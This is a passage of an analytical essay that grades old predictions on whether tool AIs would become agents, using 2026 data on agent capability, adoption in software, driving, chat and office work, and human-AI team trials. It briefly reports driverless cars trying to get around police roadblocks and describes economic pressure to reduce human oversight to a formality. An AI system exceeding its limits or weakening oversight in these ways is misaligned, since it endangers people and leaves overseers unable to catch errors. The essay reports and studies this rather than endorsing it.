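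The measurements also differ from what the compounding formula predicts. If errors occurred at a constant rate, as the formula assumes, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The first estimates for Opus 4.6, before a correction in March 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. Failures seem to depend heavily on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even an agent with a longer horizon may therefore be unreliable on some tasks of that length.

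Ordinary work is harder for agents than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or contractor unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November tests also had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

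*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong argument against using the chart to predict when AI will take over whole jobs, but a weaker one against the claim that agents work, since even a much shorter horizon is far beyond AutoGPT's.

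### Grading the three tests

Tools were turned into agents, but this doesn't clearly refute Karnofsky's claim. Hobbyists started connecting models to action loops within weeks of getting access to GPT-3, and large companies later made it a business. Karnofsky had imagined an owner who would be afraid to let a uniquely powerful machine loose. The people who built and bought agents mostly wanted code written or forms filled in, and they had much less to fear from a weak system.

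That difference is also his best defence, because he was writing about an AGI, and a reasonable person might run AutoGPT but refuse to connect a superintelligence to the internet. On that reading, the claim is undecided. His broader remark, that people wait until they are very confident of safety, is easier to check. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous ones. Companies may have run tests that they did not publish, but the public record gives little support for his remark.

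**Tallinn's claim that turning tools into agents would be easy partly held.** He was right about the master program, which hobbyists wrote in days. But adding it to GPT-3 or GPT-4 did not produce an agent that could finish long tasks. That was not trivial, because it took further years of work on the models, including training them to act.

Tallinn could reply that he was describing an oracle clever enough to improve its own code, which GPT-4 was not. Perhaps a much stronger predictor would need only the loop. Nobody has tested this on a leading model, because developers now train their best models to act before selling them. With those models, a few large developers have already done the difficult part, and the last step of adding the master program has become trivial for everyone else. METR can connect a new model to an existing wrapper and start testing it, and small companies build products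 the same way.

The extra training counts against the claim that turning tools into agents would be "trivial", but not against the prediction that it would happen, which was about the outcome rather than the method. If anything, the training is further evidence of the temptation to build agents, since companies spent heavily on it to get models that could act.

The prediction that these agents would work failed for 2023 but held for 2026. In 2023, AutoGPT could not reliably finish long jobs. By early 2026, the best agents could finish about half of the well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person around 12 hours, without anyone approving each step. A grader who requires dependable performance on ordinary office work could fairly choose "partly held". Tallinn used "powerful optimizer" to mean a system that could rewrite itself or change the future irreversibly, which is a much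 higher bar. These results do not show that an agent could do either, so that part of his claim remains undecided.

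## Did agents replace tools in everyday use?

Claim 4 is Gwern's prediction that people would systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse. His economic argument is first about what customers want and then about speed. Gwern wrote that people want the money from a trade, not excellent advice on which share to hold for the next few microseconds. Likewise, a driver wants to be at the destination, and good directions are a substitute for that.

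### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose an AI takes over a share p of a job, measured by the time that share used to take, and does it s times faster. A person still does the rest at the old pace. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the speed-up of the whole job:

`speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)`

If an AI takes over nine hours of a ten-hour job and works 100 times faster, p is 0.9 and s is 100. Those nine hours shrink to about five and a half minutes, but the person's remaining hour does not change. The job now takes about 65 minutes, roughly 9 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the job more than 10 times faster while the human step remains. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions, so no improvement to the program can make those decisions more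 than twice as fast.

The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. If the AI in the ten-hour job were twice as fast as a human, the job would take five and a half hours, and removing the human step would save 18% of that time. If the AI were 100 times as fast, removing the step would save 92%. Gwern concluded that a company might eventually replace the person with an AI that was worse in many respects, just because it was faster or cheaper.

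Amdahl's law describes one job at a time, but a person can supervise several. Running ten agents at once doesn't finish any single job sooner, but it gets far more done in a day. Programmers already work like this. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The supervisor's attention is still a limit, because someone whose jobs each need an hour of it can finish only eight in a working day. Supervisors can raise that number by giving each job less attention, and Gwern saw signs of this in the US Air Force, which could not hire enough people to oversee its drones. He thought the pressure of work was slowly reducing their oversight to a formality.

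Yudkowsky had also explained in 2012 why most software acts without asking. He thought that consulting a person is usually too much trouble or adds too little, and that we overestimate how many programs do it because those are the ones we see. He was right about software in general, but that includes programs such as memory allocators, which never competed with advisory tools for customers. Gwern's claim is better tested on jobs where a person could either act on an AI's advice or hand over the whole job.

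### People, computing and decisions

A grader can judge whether agents are "preferred" by the number of people who use them, the amount of computing they use, or the number of decisions that take effect without human approval. These measures can give very different results.

In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of AI models, to calculate the share of all tokens that belonged to agentic responses. They counted a response as agentic if it ended with a tool call.

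| Month | Agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 50.6% |
| September 2026 | 76.8% |

The share had stayed just above 8% throughout the summer of 2025. It rose every month after 29 September, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its programming agent, Claude Code. This roughly fits Gwern's condition, under which customers would hold back while agents were considerably worse and switch once they had improved. The timing alone cannot prove that the release caused the rise.

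Agents look more dominant when usage is measured in tokens rather than requests. In a sample of OpenRouter's traffic from June to October 2026, agent and programming tasks took two thirds of the tokens but made up only about a quarter of the requests, because their requests were on average five to six times as long as the others. Part of that length is repetition, since a wrapper sends the model its whole history again at every step. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that about 90% of tokens at Cursor were stored context that the model was rereading, and only 0.6% were new output.

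OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and people who pick from hundreds of models aren't typical users. Many tool calls only look something up and don't change anything. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 programs that agents can call, and found that programs that can change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. A download doesn't prove that an agent ever used the program, but developers were clearly equipping agents to do more than read.

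Most of the other usage figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI, Cursor and Waymo benefit if their agents look popular, and several smaller firms that publish statistics on AI-written code sell products for measuring or checking such code.

### Software

Programming gives the clearest answer, because programmers can get both kinds of AI in the same product. Cursor's autocomplete suggests code that the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Cursor's agent takes an instruction, then edits files and runs commands by itself. In March 2025, Cursor had 2.5 autocomplete users for every agent user. By early 2026, it had two agent users for every autocomplete user, according to company data reported in InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model*.

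A programmer who uses both features can be counted on both sides of that ratio. Cursor also promotes its agents heavily, and the new version of the editor added a separate screen for managing them. One customer complained of losing any connection to the code, and another said that constantly reviewing an agent's work made it impossible to concentrate. But customers could still use the ordinary editor, and the ratio had reversed before the new screen appeared.

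People have been slower to let agents make decisions than to use them. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor that analysed Cursor's spring report, the share of agent-written changes that reached a commit (a saved version of the code) without a separate step in which a person accepted them rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% on 16 May. A programmer who skips that step can still read the changes later, for example when a colleague asks to merge them into the shared code, so Gergely goes too far in describing a similar jump, from 10% to around 40%, as developers no longer personally checking the code.

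Such a request to merge is called a pull request, and people now often make the decision there. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, found that agents opened nearly half of the pull requests at the companies that had adopted AI most. Its definition is generous, since a pull request qualifies if it includes even one commit by an agent. At Cursor itself, agents running on remote computers wrote 35% of the pull requests its engineering team merged.

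In June 2026, customers merged between 59% and 67% of the pull requests that Cursor's remote agents opened for them, depending on how long the conversation with the agent had been. Agents were much more likely to open a pull request when people kept giving them instructions. About a third of conversations with a single instruction led to one, compared with more than four in five of those with at least 12.

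In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Many programmers sometimes skipped checking code they didn't fully trust, presumably because checking took too long. This fits Gwern's argument about speed better than an argument that agents had earned trust.

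Claim 4 held for software. More Cursor users chose the agent than the autocomplete, even though many programmers still doubted the quality of its work. Someone who judges the claim only by who makes the decisions could grade it "partly held", because people still decide whether to accept much of the code.

### Driving

Karnofsky's original example of a tool was Google Maps, and the corresponding agent is a self-driving car. Google's sister company Waymo sells rides in such cars. Waymo (2026) reported in its September safety figures that its vehicles had covered 270 million miles without a human driver, and estimated that they had prevented 841 crashes with injuries. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week, and that by its own analysis its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable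 human drivers.

Waymo produced all of these safety figures, but it publishes the data and method behind them. If they are roughly right, the agent is not considerably worse than a person with a navigation app at avoiding injuries on the roads where it operates. But it has replaced very few drivers. Half a million rides a week is tiny in a country with more than 200 million licensed drivers, most of whom live where Waymo does not run and drive themselves, often with directions from Google Maps.

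The last step, removing the person, has taken most of the time. Understanding AI notes that Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, could already handle freeways in 2013 with an employee supervising. Thirteen years later, Waymo still has trouble on freeways without a supervisor. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 to update the software, but continued service on city streets. In November, Fortune reported, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

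Gwern made an exception for legal regulation, and the Californian ban clearly falls under it. The claim is therefore undecided for driving. It is about what people prefer, and most drivers have never been able to choose between a driverless ride and a map. A stricter grader could say "failed", arguing that the tool still has almost the whole market ten years after Gwern's essay, and that driverless rides have expanded slowly as much because of the product as because of the law.

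Counting decisions makes the answer less clear, because a person who follows a navigation app has already handed over the choice of route. Gwern described such drivers as "appendages" of the app, whose combined turns can change a city's traffic. The app is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, since the driver sees the route first and can ignore it. But people who follow a tool without thinking have less control than that definition implies.

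### Chat

In everyday conversation, people still use chatbots mainly to ask for information or advice. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a study of consumer use up to mid-2025, classed 49% of messages as "asking", and found that this category was growing and that users rated it highly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to complete a task at work as outside it, and that asking was still the largest category outside work.

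The title of that second report could mislead someone judging Gwern's predictions. OpenAI counts a message as "doing" if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an edited letter or a piece of analysis. If the user then reads the letter and sends it, ChatGPT has worked as a tool. The share of "doing" messages therefore doesn't measure agent use, and could reach 100% even if nobody used an agent. The figures also miss some agent use because they leave out Codex, OpenAI's main agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot.

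ChatGPT Agent, one of OpenAI's early attempts to sell a general agent to this audience, did badly. It launched in July 2025 to do jobs on a subscriber's computer, such as buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported that OpenAI had hoped 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use it. It peaked at about four million users, or 11% of the much smaller group who paid. Within months the number fell below one million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. The agent was slow and unreliable and had security problems, so Gwern could fairly say that it was considerably worse than the alternative. But many people also did not know what to use it for, which better software would not necessarily fix.

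An experiment suggests that habit matters as well. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes people working in a program with both ordinary controls and an AI assistant that could operate it for them. In one condition, the researchers told participants to rely on the assistant as much as possible, but this raised average use only modestly, and some participants still used it rarely or never. Each successful request replaced a series of clicks, however, so counting requests understates how much work the assistant took over.

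Use of agents has since grown quickly from a low base. In July 2026, OpenAI put the weekly users of its two agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, at 10 million. The Next Web (2026) cautions that nobody had audited this company estimate. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that the figure was over 35 million by the end of September, compared with more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. The agent products still had only about 3% as many users as ChatGPT, and many of those users were using them for their jobs.

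OpenAI is trying again with consumers. At its September conference it introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026) reported that in December OpenAI opened one of them, a personal agent called Dots, to Plus subscribers. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers by then, so Dots will be a much larger test than ChatGPT Agent was.

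For consumer chat, claim 4 had failed by December 2026. No law stopped people from using these agents, and poor quality explains only part of the result. Gwern assumed that advice is always a substitute for something else. This is true of directions, but someone who asks what a word means or whether a rash looks serious often just wants an answer and has no further task to give an agent. The best objection to this grade is that it may be premature, since agent use more than tripled in about ten weeks.

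### Office work

Businesses are in between. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used June 2026 data to compare Codex with ChatGPT in three groups. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and two of the others were paid contractors.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
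| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The middle row would support opposite grades. More than four in five people in organisations had not used the agent in a month, yet it produced most of the text and code that their organisations got from OpenAI. The gap is even wider among individuals, where the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average person did on ChatGPT. The comparison counts only output tokens, so rereading old context does not inflate it.

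Codex and ChatGPT do not divide cleanly into an agent and a tool. Some people use Codex just to talk, and ChatGPT can search the web or run code. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex involved at least one tool call, compared with 21.9% of those with ChatGPT.

People are also giving Codex longer tasks. From the start of the year to June, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at least once each week.

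OpenAI's staff show how far the change can go, but they are a poor guide to other offices. They have no limits on use, know the models unusually well and share advice on how to use them. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on the model's capability, every group with access to the same model would use it in much the same way. The large differences between groups suggest that adoption also depends on access to the right files, what managers expect and whether somebody has time to review the results. Gwern mentions none of these factors in his account of the market, and they could slow adoption for years even in offices where agents already work well.

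Neither count measures how often an office agent acts without approval. The closest public evidence is the AI Agent Index's autonomy ratings, in which business agents often needed little human involvement after a customer set them up. Those ratings describe what the products allow, and companies may use the products more cautiously.

Claim 4 partly held for office work. In organisations that used OpenAI's products, agents produced most of the output, but only a minority of workers used them.

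### Choosing an overall grade

Gwern was writing about a market, so the best measure would be how much customers spend on each kind of AI for the same work. No public figures give a clean breakdown. The amount of computing used is a closer proxy for spending than the number of users, because many businesses pay by the token, and agents were using much more computing than tools by September 2026. A grader who gives most weight to paid work could reasonably say the claim held.

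However, his exceptions make that grade too easy to reach. Besides law and fear of disasters, he allowed for "idiosyncratic situations", which could excuse almost any failure. An exception should count only where someone can name the particular law or defect that kept customers away. California's freeway ban and the faults of ChatGPT Agent both meet that standard. The hundreds of millions of people who are satisfied with a chatbot's answers are not an exception of this kind, because they are choosing a tool that does what they want.

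The claim partly held. Agents quickly overtook tools in programming, where the result is a finished piece of work and waiting for a person slows the work down a lot. But Gwern wrote "systematically," which covers far more than programming, and in December 2026 most people who used AI still used it mainly for information and drafts.

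## Do people with tools outperform agents alone?

A company may replace a person with an agent just because waiting for approval is slow. Claims 5 and 6, however, are about whether a person makes an AI's work better or worse.

Karnofsky expected human-computer teams to outperform people before computers alone did. In the phone call recorded in Karnofsky and Tallinn, he applied this even to the study of intelligence. He thought better software might teach people so much about designing an AGI that the Singularity Institute's work, done with the tools of 2011, would be obsolete before anyone built one. Gwern described a later stage, in which the AI has improved so much that the person checking it loses practice and causes more mistakes than they correct.

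Karnofsky and Gwern can both be right about the same field at different times. Karnofsky's claim implies a period when a person and the AI together outperform people working alone, but the AI alone does not. Gwern's implies a later period when the AI alone does at least as well as the two together. Testing both claims requires a trial that compares a person, the AI and the two together on the same tasks. Many trials only compare people with and without AI, so they can't test Gwern's claim.

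Some arithmetic shows how a person can become a hindrance without getting any worse. Suppose the AI answers a share a of questions correctly. The person corrects a share c of its mistakes and spoils a share d of its right answers:

`team accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c`

The team beats the AI alone only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of answers the AI gets right, c is the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and d is the share of its right answers that the person spoils. So c must be more than 2.7 times d when the AI is right 73% of the time, and more than 99 times d when it is right 99% of the time.

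### Chess and Go

Gwern's main example is advanced chess, where the human players went from being an asset to being a source of mistakes around 2007. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, weaker players were letting their programs choose most of the moves. Some later human errors were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly before the game, by preparing openings.

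This history of the game fits Gwern's claim well, but it isn't a trial, and Gwern gives no results for the same program playing with and without a partner. It is less clear whether the history fits Karnofsky's claim. Garry Kasparov played the first well-known advanced chess match in 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten him without human help during the games. But years earlier, a grandmaster with a program to catch blunders could probably have beaten the same grandmaster playing without one, even if nobody had staged such a match.

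Go is a clearer problem for Karnofsky. As late as 2013, the best Go programs needed a large handicap to beat strong professionals, so a champion had little use for their advice. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Between those dates, no team of a professional and a program is known to have surpassed the top players. Karnofsky's order depends on a period when AI is good enough to help an expert but not to win alone, and in Go that period was very short.

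### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. The researchers searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported all three results. These described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of the agents now on sale were released. The researchers compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the usual spread of individual results.

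The human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large difference. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The averages combine two opposite results, which match the disagreement between Karnofsky and Gwern almost exactly. Teams of people and AI outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (an effect size of −0.54).

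Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The participants reduced the AI's mistakes from 27 to 10 per 100 birds, but added a net four per 100 hotel reviews. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing participants the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

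The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed list of options, but better by 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to rule out no effect, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Three experiments instead assigned each side certain parts of the job in advance. Their teams came out slightly ahead, though again the result was compatible with no effect. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the same 74 papers and argues that many of the experiments gave people little chance to learn, so they could not adapt to the AI. The losses may therefore not be permanent.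 A radiologist who gets years of feedback on which of the AI's warnings were correct may learn when to overrule it, unlike a volunteer who spends half an hour on hotel reviews. But the AI may also change faster than the radiologist can learn which warnings to trust.

### Doctors

In trials with language models, the AI alone has mostly outperformed people using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to an hour to work through written cases. The doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, not significantly different from the 74% scored by those with only the usual references. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

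The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had carefully written the prompt for GPT-4's solo runs, while the doctors had no special training in prompting it. Still, GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors working without it on this test, and the doctors using GPT-4 did not, the opposite of the order Karnofsky expected.

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and a Google model on 302 difficult published cases, measuring how often the right diagnosis appeared in a list of up to ten. The model alone scored 59%, doctors using it 52%, and doctors using internet searches and other standard resources 44%. The model helped the doctors, but on this measure they would have done better by submitting its list unchanged.

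A 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on deciding what to do for a patient, which is a more open question than naming the disease. Doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

All of these trials used written cases, for which someone had already talked to the patient, chosen the tests and left out most of the irrelevant details. The "AI alone" results therefore cover only the last step of a diagnosis.

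### Programmers

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20%. METR also had an agent attempt 18 of the tasks alone. Its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge. So in early 2025, on projects like these, the best option was an expert working without AI.

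METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no gain. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Because few people still want to work without AI, it is becoming hard to measure what a person can do alone.

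These trials measured how long people took, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent's work improves when someone checks it. Agents alone do very well where a computer can score the result. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) describes a test where agents had up to 12 hours to improve working programs, and Anthropic's model beat the experts' versions on 86 tasks. But agents fell short on the real work in Hong's tests. Cursor's customers also left many of their remote agents' pull requests unmerged, though nobody has checked how often that was the right decision.

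### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

Research is the field Karnofsky cared about most, and the best recent evidence comes from two tests with similar names and quite different results.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist attacks. A model or a human expert acted as the researcher and described an experiment, which a separate coding agent carried out and reported on. The researcher then planned the next one, using up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up beforehand, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

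They scored models by how efficiently they used the chip:

`compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach a score / model's chip time to reach the same score`

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the chip time of the best experts. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The experts used the same coding agent as the models, so the trial in effect compared a person directing an agent with a model directing the same agent. The model did better, which is good evidence for Gwern's view. But the rules barred experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so the trial doesn't show how an expert who could consult Opus 5.5 would have done.

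Such an expert could plausibly help. The strongest human attempts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. The problems also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of that drop, and the experts did not attempt this harder version. The test also had little to do with breakthroughs, because none of the 540 model solutions the researchers classified contained an invented component, and none of the experts' solutions did either.

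The speed of progress may matter more than the exact score. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. At that rate, a model goes from half as efficient as the experts to twice as efficient in six months, whereas in chess, people remained useful partners during the game for about a decade.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a different skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude wrote the proposals, and human researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final 92 comparisons included only those where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Fable 5, and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah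 Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With so few comparisons, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking means little. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, so it must have got most of the other 18 wrong. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how closely each answer addresses it.

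In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators distinguished between taste in research that is easy to verify and taste in research that is hard to verify. This distinction probably explains part of the gap between the two tests, but they also define success differently. A model wins in TasteVal if its experiments work, and in TASTE if it agrees with experts. A model with better judgement than the experts would therefore lose points in TASTE wherever they were wrong.

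The same problem affects *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers researchers published that year. The agents fell well short of the human community, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

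At checking finished research, people with AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people without it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams in assessing research*, compared the three kinds of team at testing whether social science results could be reproduced. An early version of the paper appeared in January 2025, so the AI the teams used was much weaker than today's.

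In mathematics, AI agents working with a person have proved a new result, but it does not show whether the agents would have done worse alone. Radar Digital reported that on 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. No person had proved this case. AI agents did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. To learn how much Pagano contributed, DeepMind would have to give the same agents the same problem without him.

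### What a person is for besides accuracy

A hospital may want a doctor to sign a diagnosis even if the signature makes it no more accurate. The doctor can explain the decision to the patient, lose a licence for negligence and refuse an instruction from the hospital. None of these trials measured the value of this accountability and independence. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing human-AI teams only with unaided people makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values.

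Average scores are also a poor measure of rare disasters. A person who changes a few of an agent's right answers to wrong ones could still be worth having if they stop one catastrophic mistake in 10,000 cases, but an experiment with a few hundred questions would almost certainly not include such a case. Whether people notice such mistakes is a separate question.

### Grades by type of task

The grades below are for December 2026, and claim 6 holds where adding a person no longer improves the AI's result.

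| Type of task | Claim 5: teams surpass people first | Claim 6: people stop being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | Failed | Held |
| Choosing from fixed options | Held | Partly held |
| Diagnosis from written cases | Undecided | Held |
| Work on large software projects | Undecided | Failed |
| Choosing and judging research | Undecided | Undecided |

Claim 5 is undecided for diagnosis because AI already outperformed the doctors in these trials, and older diagnostic software may have helped doctors earlier. Claim 6 failed for large software projects because agents still produce a lot of work that people have good reason to reject or fix. A grader who wants a controlled trial could mark it "undecided" instead.

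Both claims partly held. Karnofsky said "any given domain", so a strict grader could mark claim 5 wrong because of Go alone. Where it held, it deserves only modest credit, since almost any useful tool will help a team outperform unaided people while the AI is still weak. Gwern made a riskier prediction, that human help would eventually make results worse. The evidence supports him on narrow tasks with a clear right answer, once the AI is better at them than the person checking its work.

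## Did acting make AI more intelligent?

The arguments for agents so far have been about speed and what customers want. In claim 7, Gwern argued that acting also makes an AI better at thinking, even on tool tasks such as classifying pictures or answering questions. He considered this his more important argument. If he was right, anyone who keeps an AI as a tool for safety gets one that is less intelligent as well as slower.

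Gwern used "acting" broadly. The term covered a neural network choosing which part of a picture to examine closely or how long to work on a hard problem, and a training program choosing which examples to use next. It also covered a system requesting new data, running experiments or designing its successor. Gwern thought that choosing would beat a fixed procedure in all these cases, partly because a system learns little from most examples, which it can already predict.

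### Ten questions instead of a thousand

Suppose a machine has a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and a light comes on above some unknown setting. A tester who wants to find that setting to within 0.001 would need about 1,000 tests at evenly spaced settings. The tester could instead start at 0.5 and choose each test after seeing the last result, trying 0.25 next if the light is on and 0.75 if it is off. Each test halves the range that could contain the setting, so ten tests are enough to narrow it to 1/1,024.

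Write ε for the precision the tester wants:

`evenly spaced tests ≈ 1/ε`

`chosen tests ≈ log2(1/ε)`

For a precision of one millionth, the numbers are 1,000,000 and 20. Gwern took the comparison from Burr Settles's 2010 survey of "active learning", in which a program chooses the examples it learns from.

The saving comes from asking questions with uncertain answers. If p is the probability that the answer is yes, the answer carries this much information on average:

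`information in bits = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)`

A yes-or-no answer gives an average of one bit of information when yes and no are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when yes has a 1% chance. Every question in the halving method has even odds, and ten one-bit answers can tell 1,024 positions apart. With evenly spaced tests, the tester could have worked out most of the answers from the others.

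Real tests can give wrong results. If each test is wrong one time in ten, all ten results are right only about 35% of the time, and one early mistake sends the search into the wrong half. Repeating each test five times and using the majority result raises the chance of success to about 92% and takes 50 tests, still far fewer than 1,000. But chosen tests have to run one after another, while a large enough laboratory could run all the evenly spaced ones at once.

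The program in the example could instead print "try 0.25 next" and wait for a person to turn the dial. It would need just as few tests, and by Karnofsky's definition it would be a tool. One of Gwern's main examples, the attention mechanism, doesn't require an agent either. Attention lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, and GPT-3 had it while still being purely a predictor. If every internal choice counts as an action, nearly all modern AI is an agent and claim 7 cannot be proved wrong. The fair test is whether an AI improves when it can act outside itself, by running searches and programs, or when it trains on the results of its own attempts.

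### The superset argument

Gwern's "trivial proof" that an agent can always match a tool can be written in one line. Let T be all the ways a tool could behave and A all the ways an agent could behave. An agent can choose only to communicate, so everything in T is also in A. If V(b) is how well behaviour b does on a task, then:

`max over b in A of V(b) ≥ max over b in T of V(b)`

The best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, for the same reason that the best item on a long list is at least as good as the best item on part of that list. But developers can't sell either one, only the systems they found by training with limited data and money.

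Gwern's proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of its actions to outweigh what it loses by exploring.

An agent can easily fail to learn when to stop. Suppose a tool answers 80% of questions correctly, and an agent built on the same model can search the web first. On half of the questions, searching raises its accuracy to 90%, and on the other half, misleading pages lower it to 60%. An agent that always searches scores 75%, worse than the tool, while one that searches only when it helps scores 85%. AutoGPT, which searched repeatedly, had this problem in practice.

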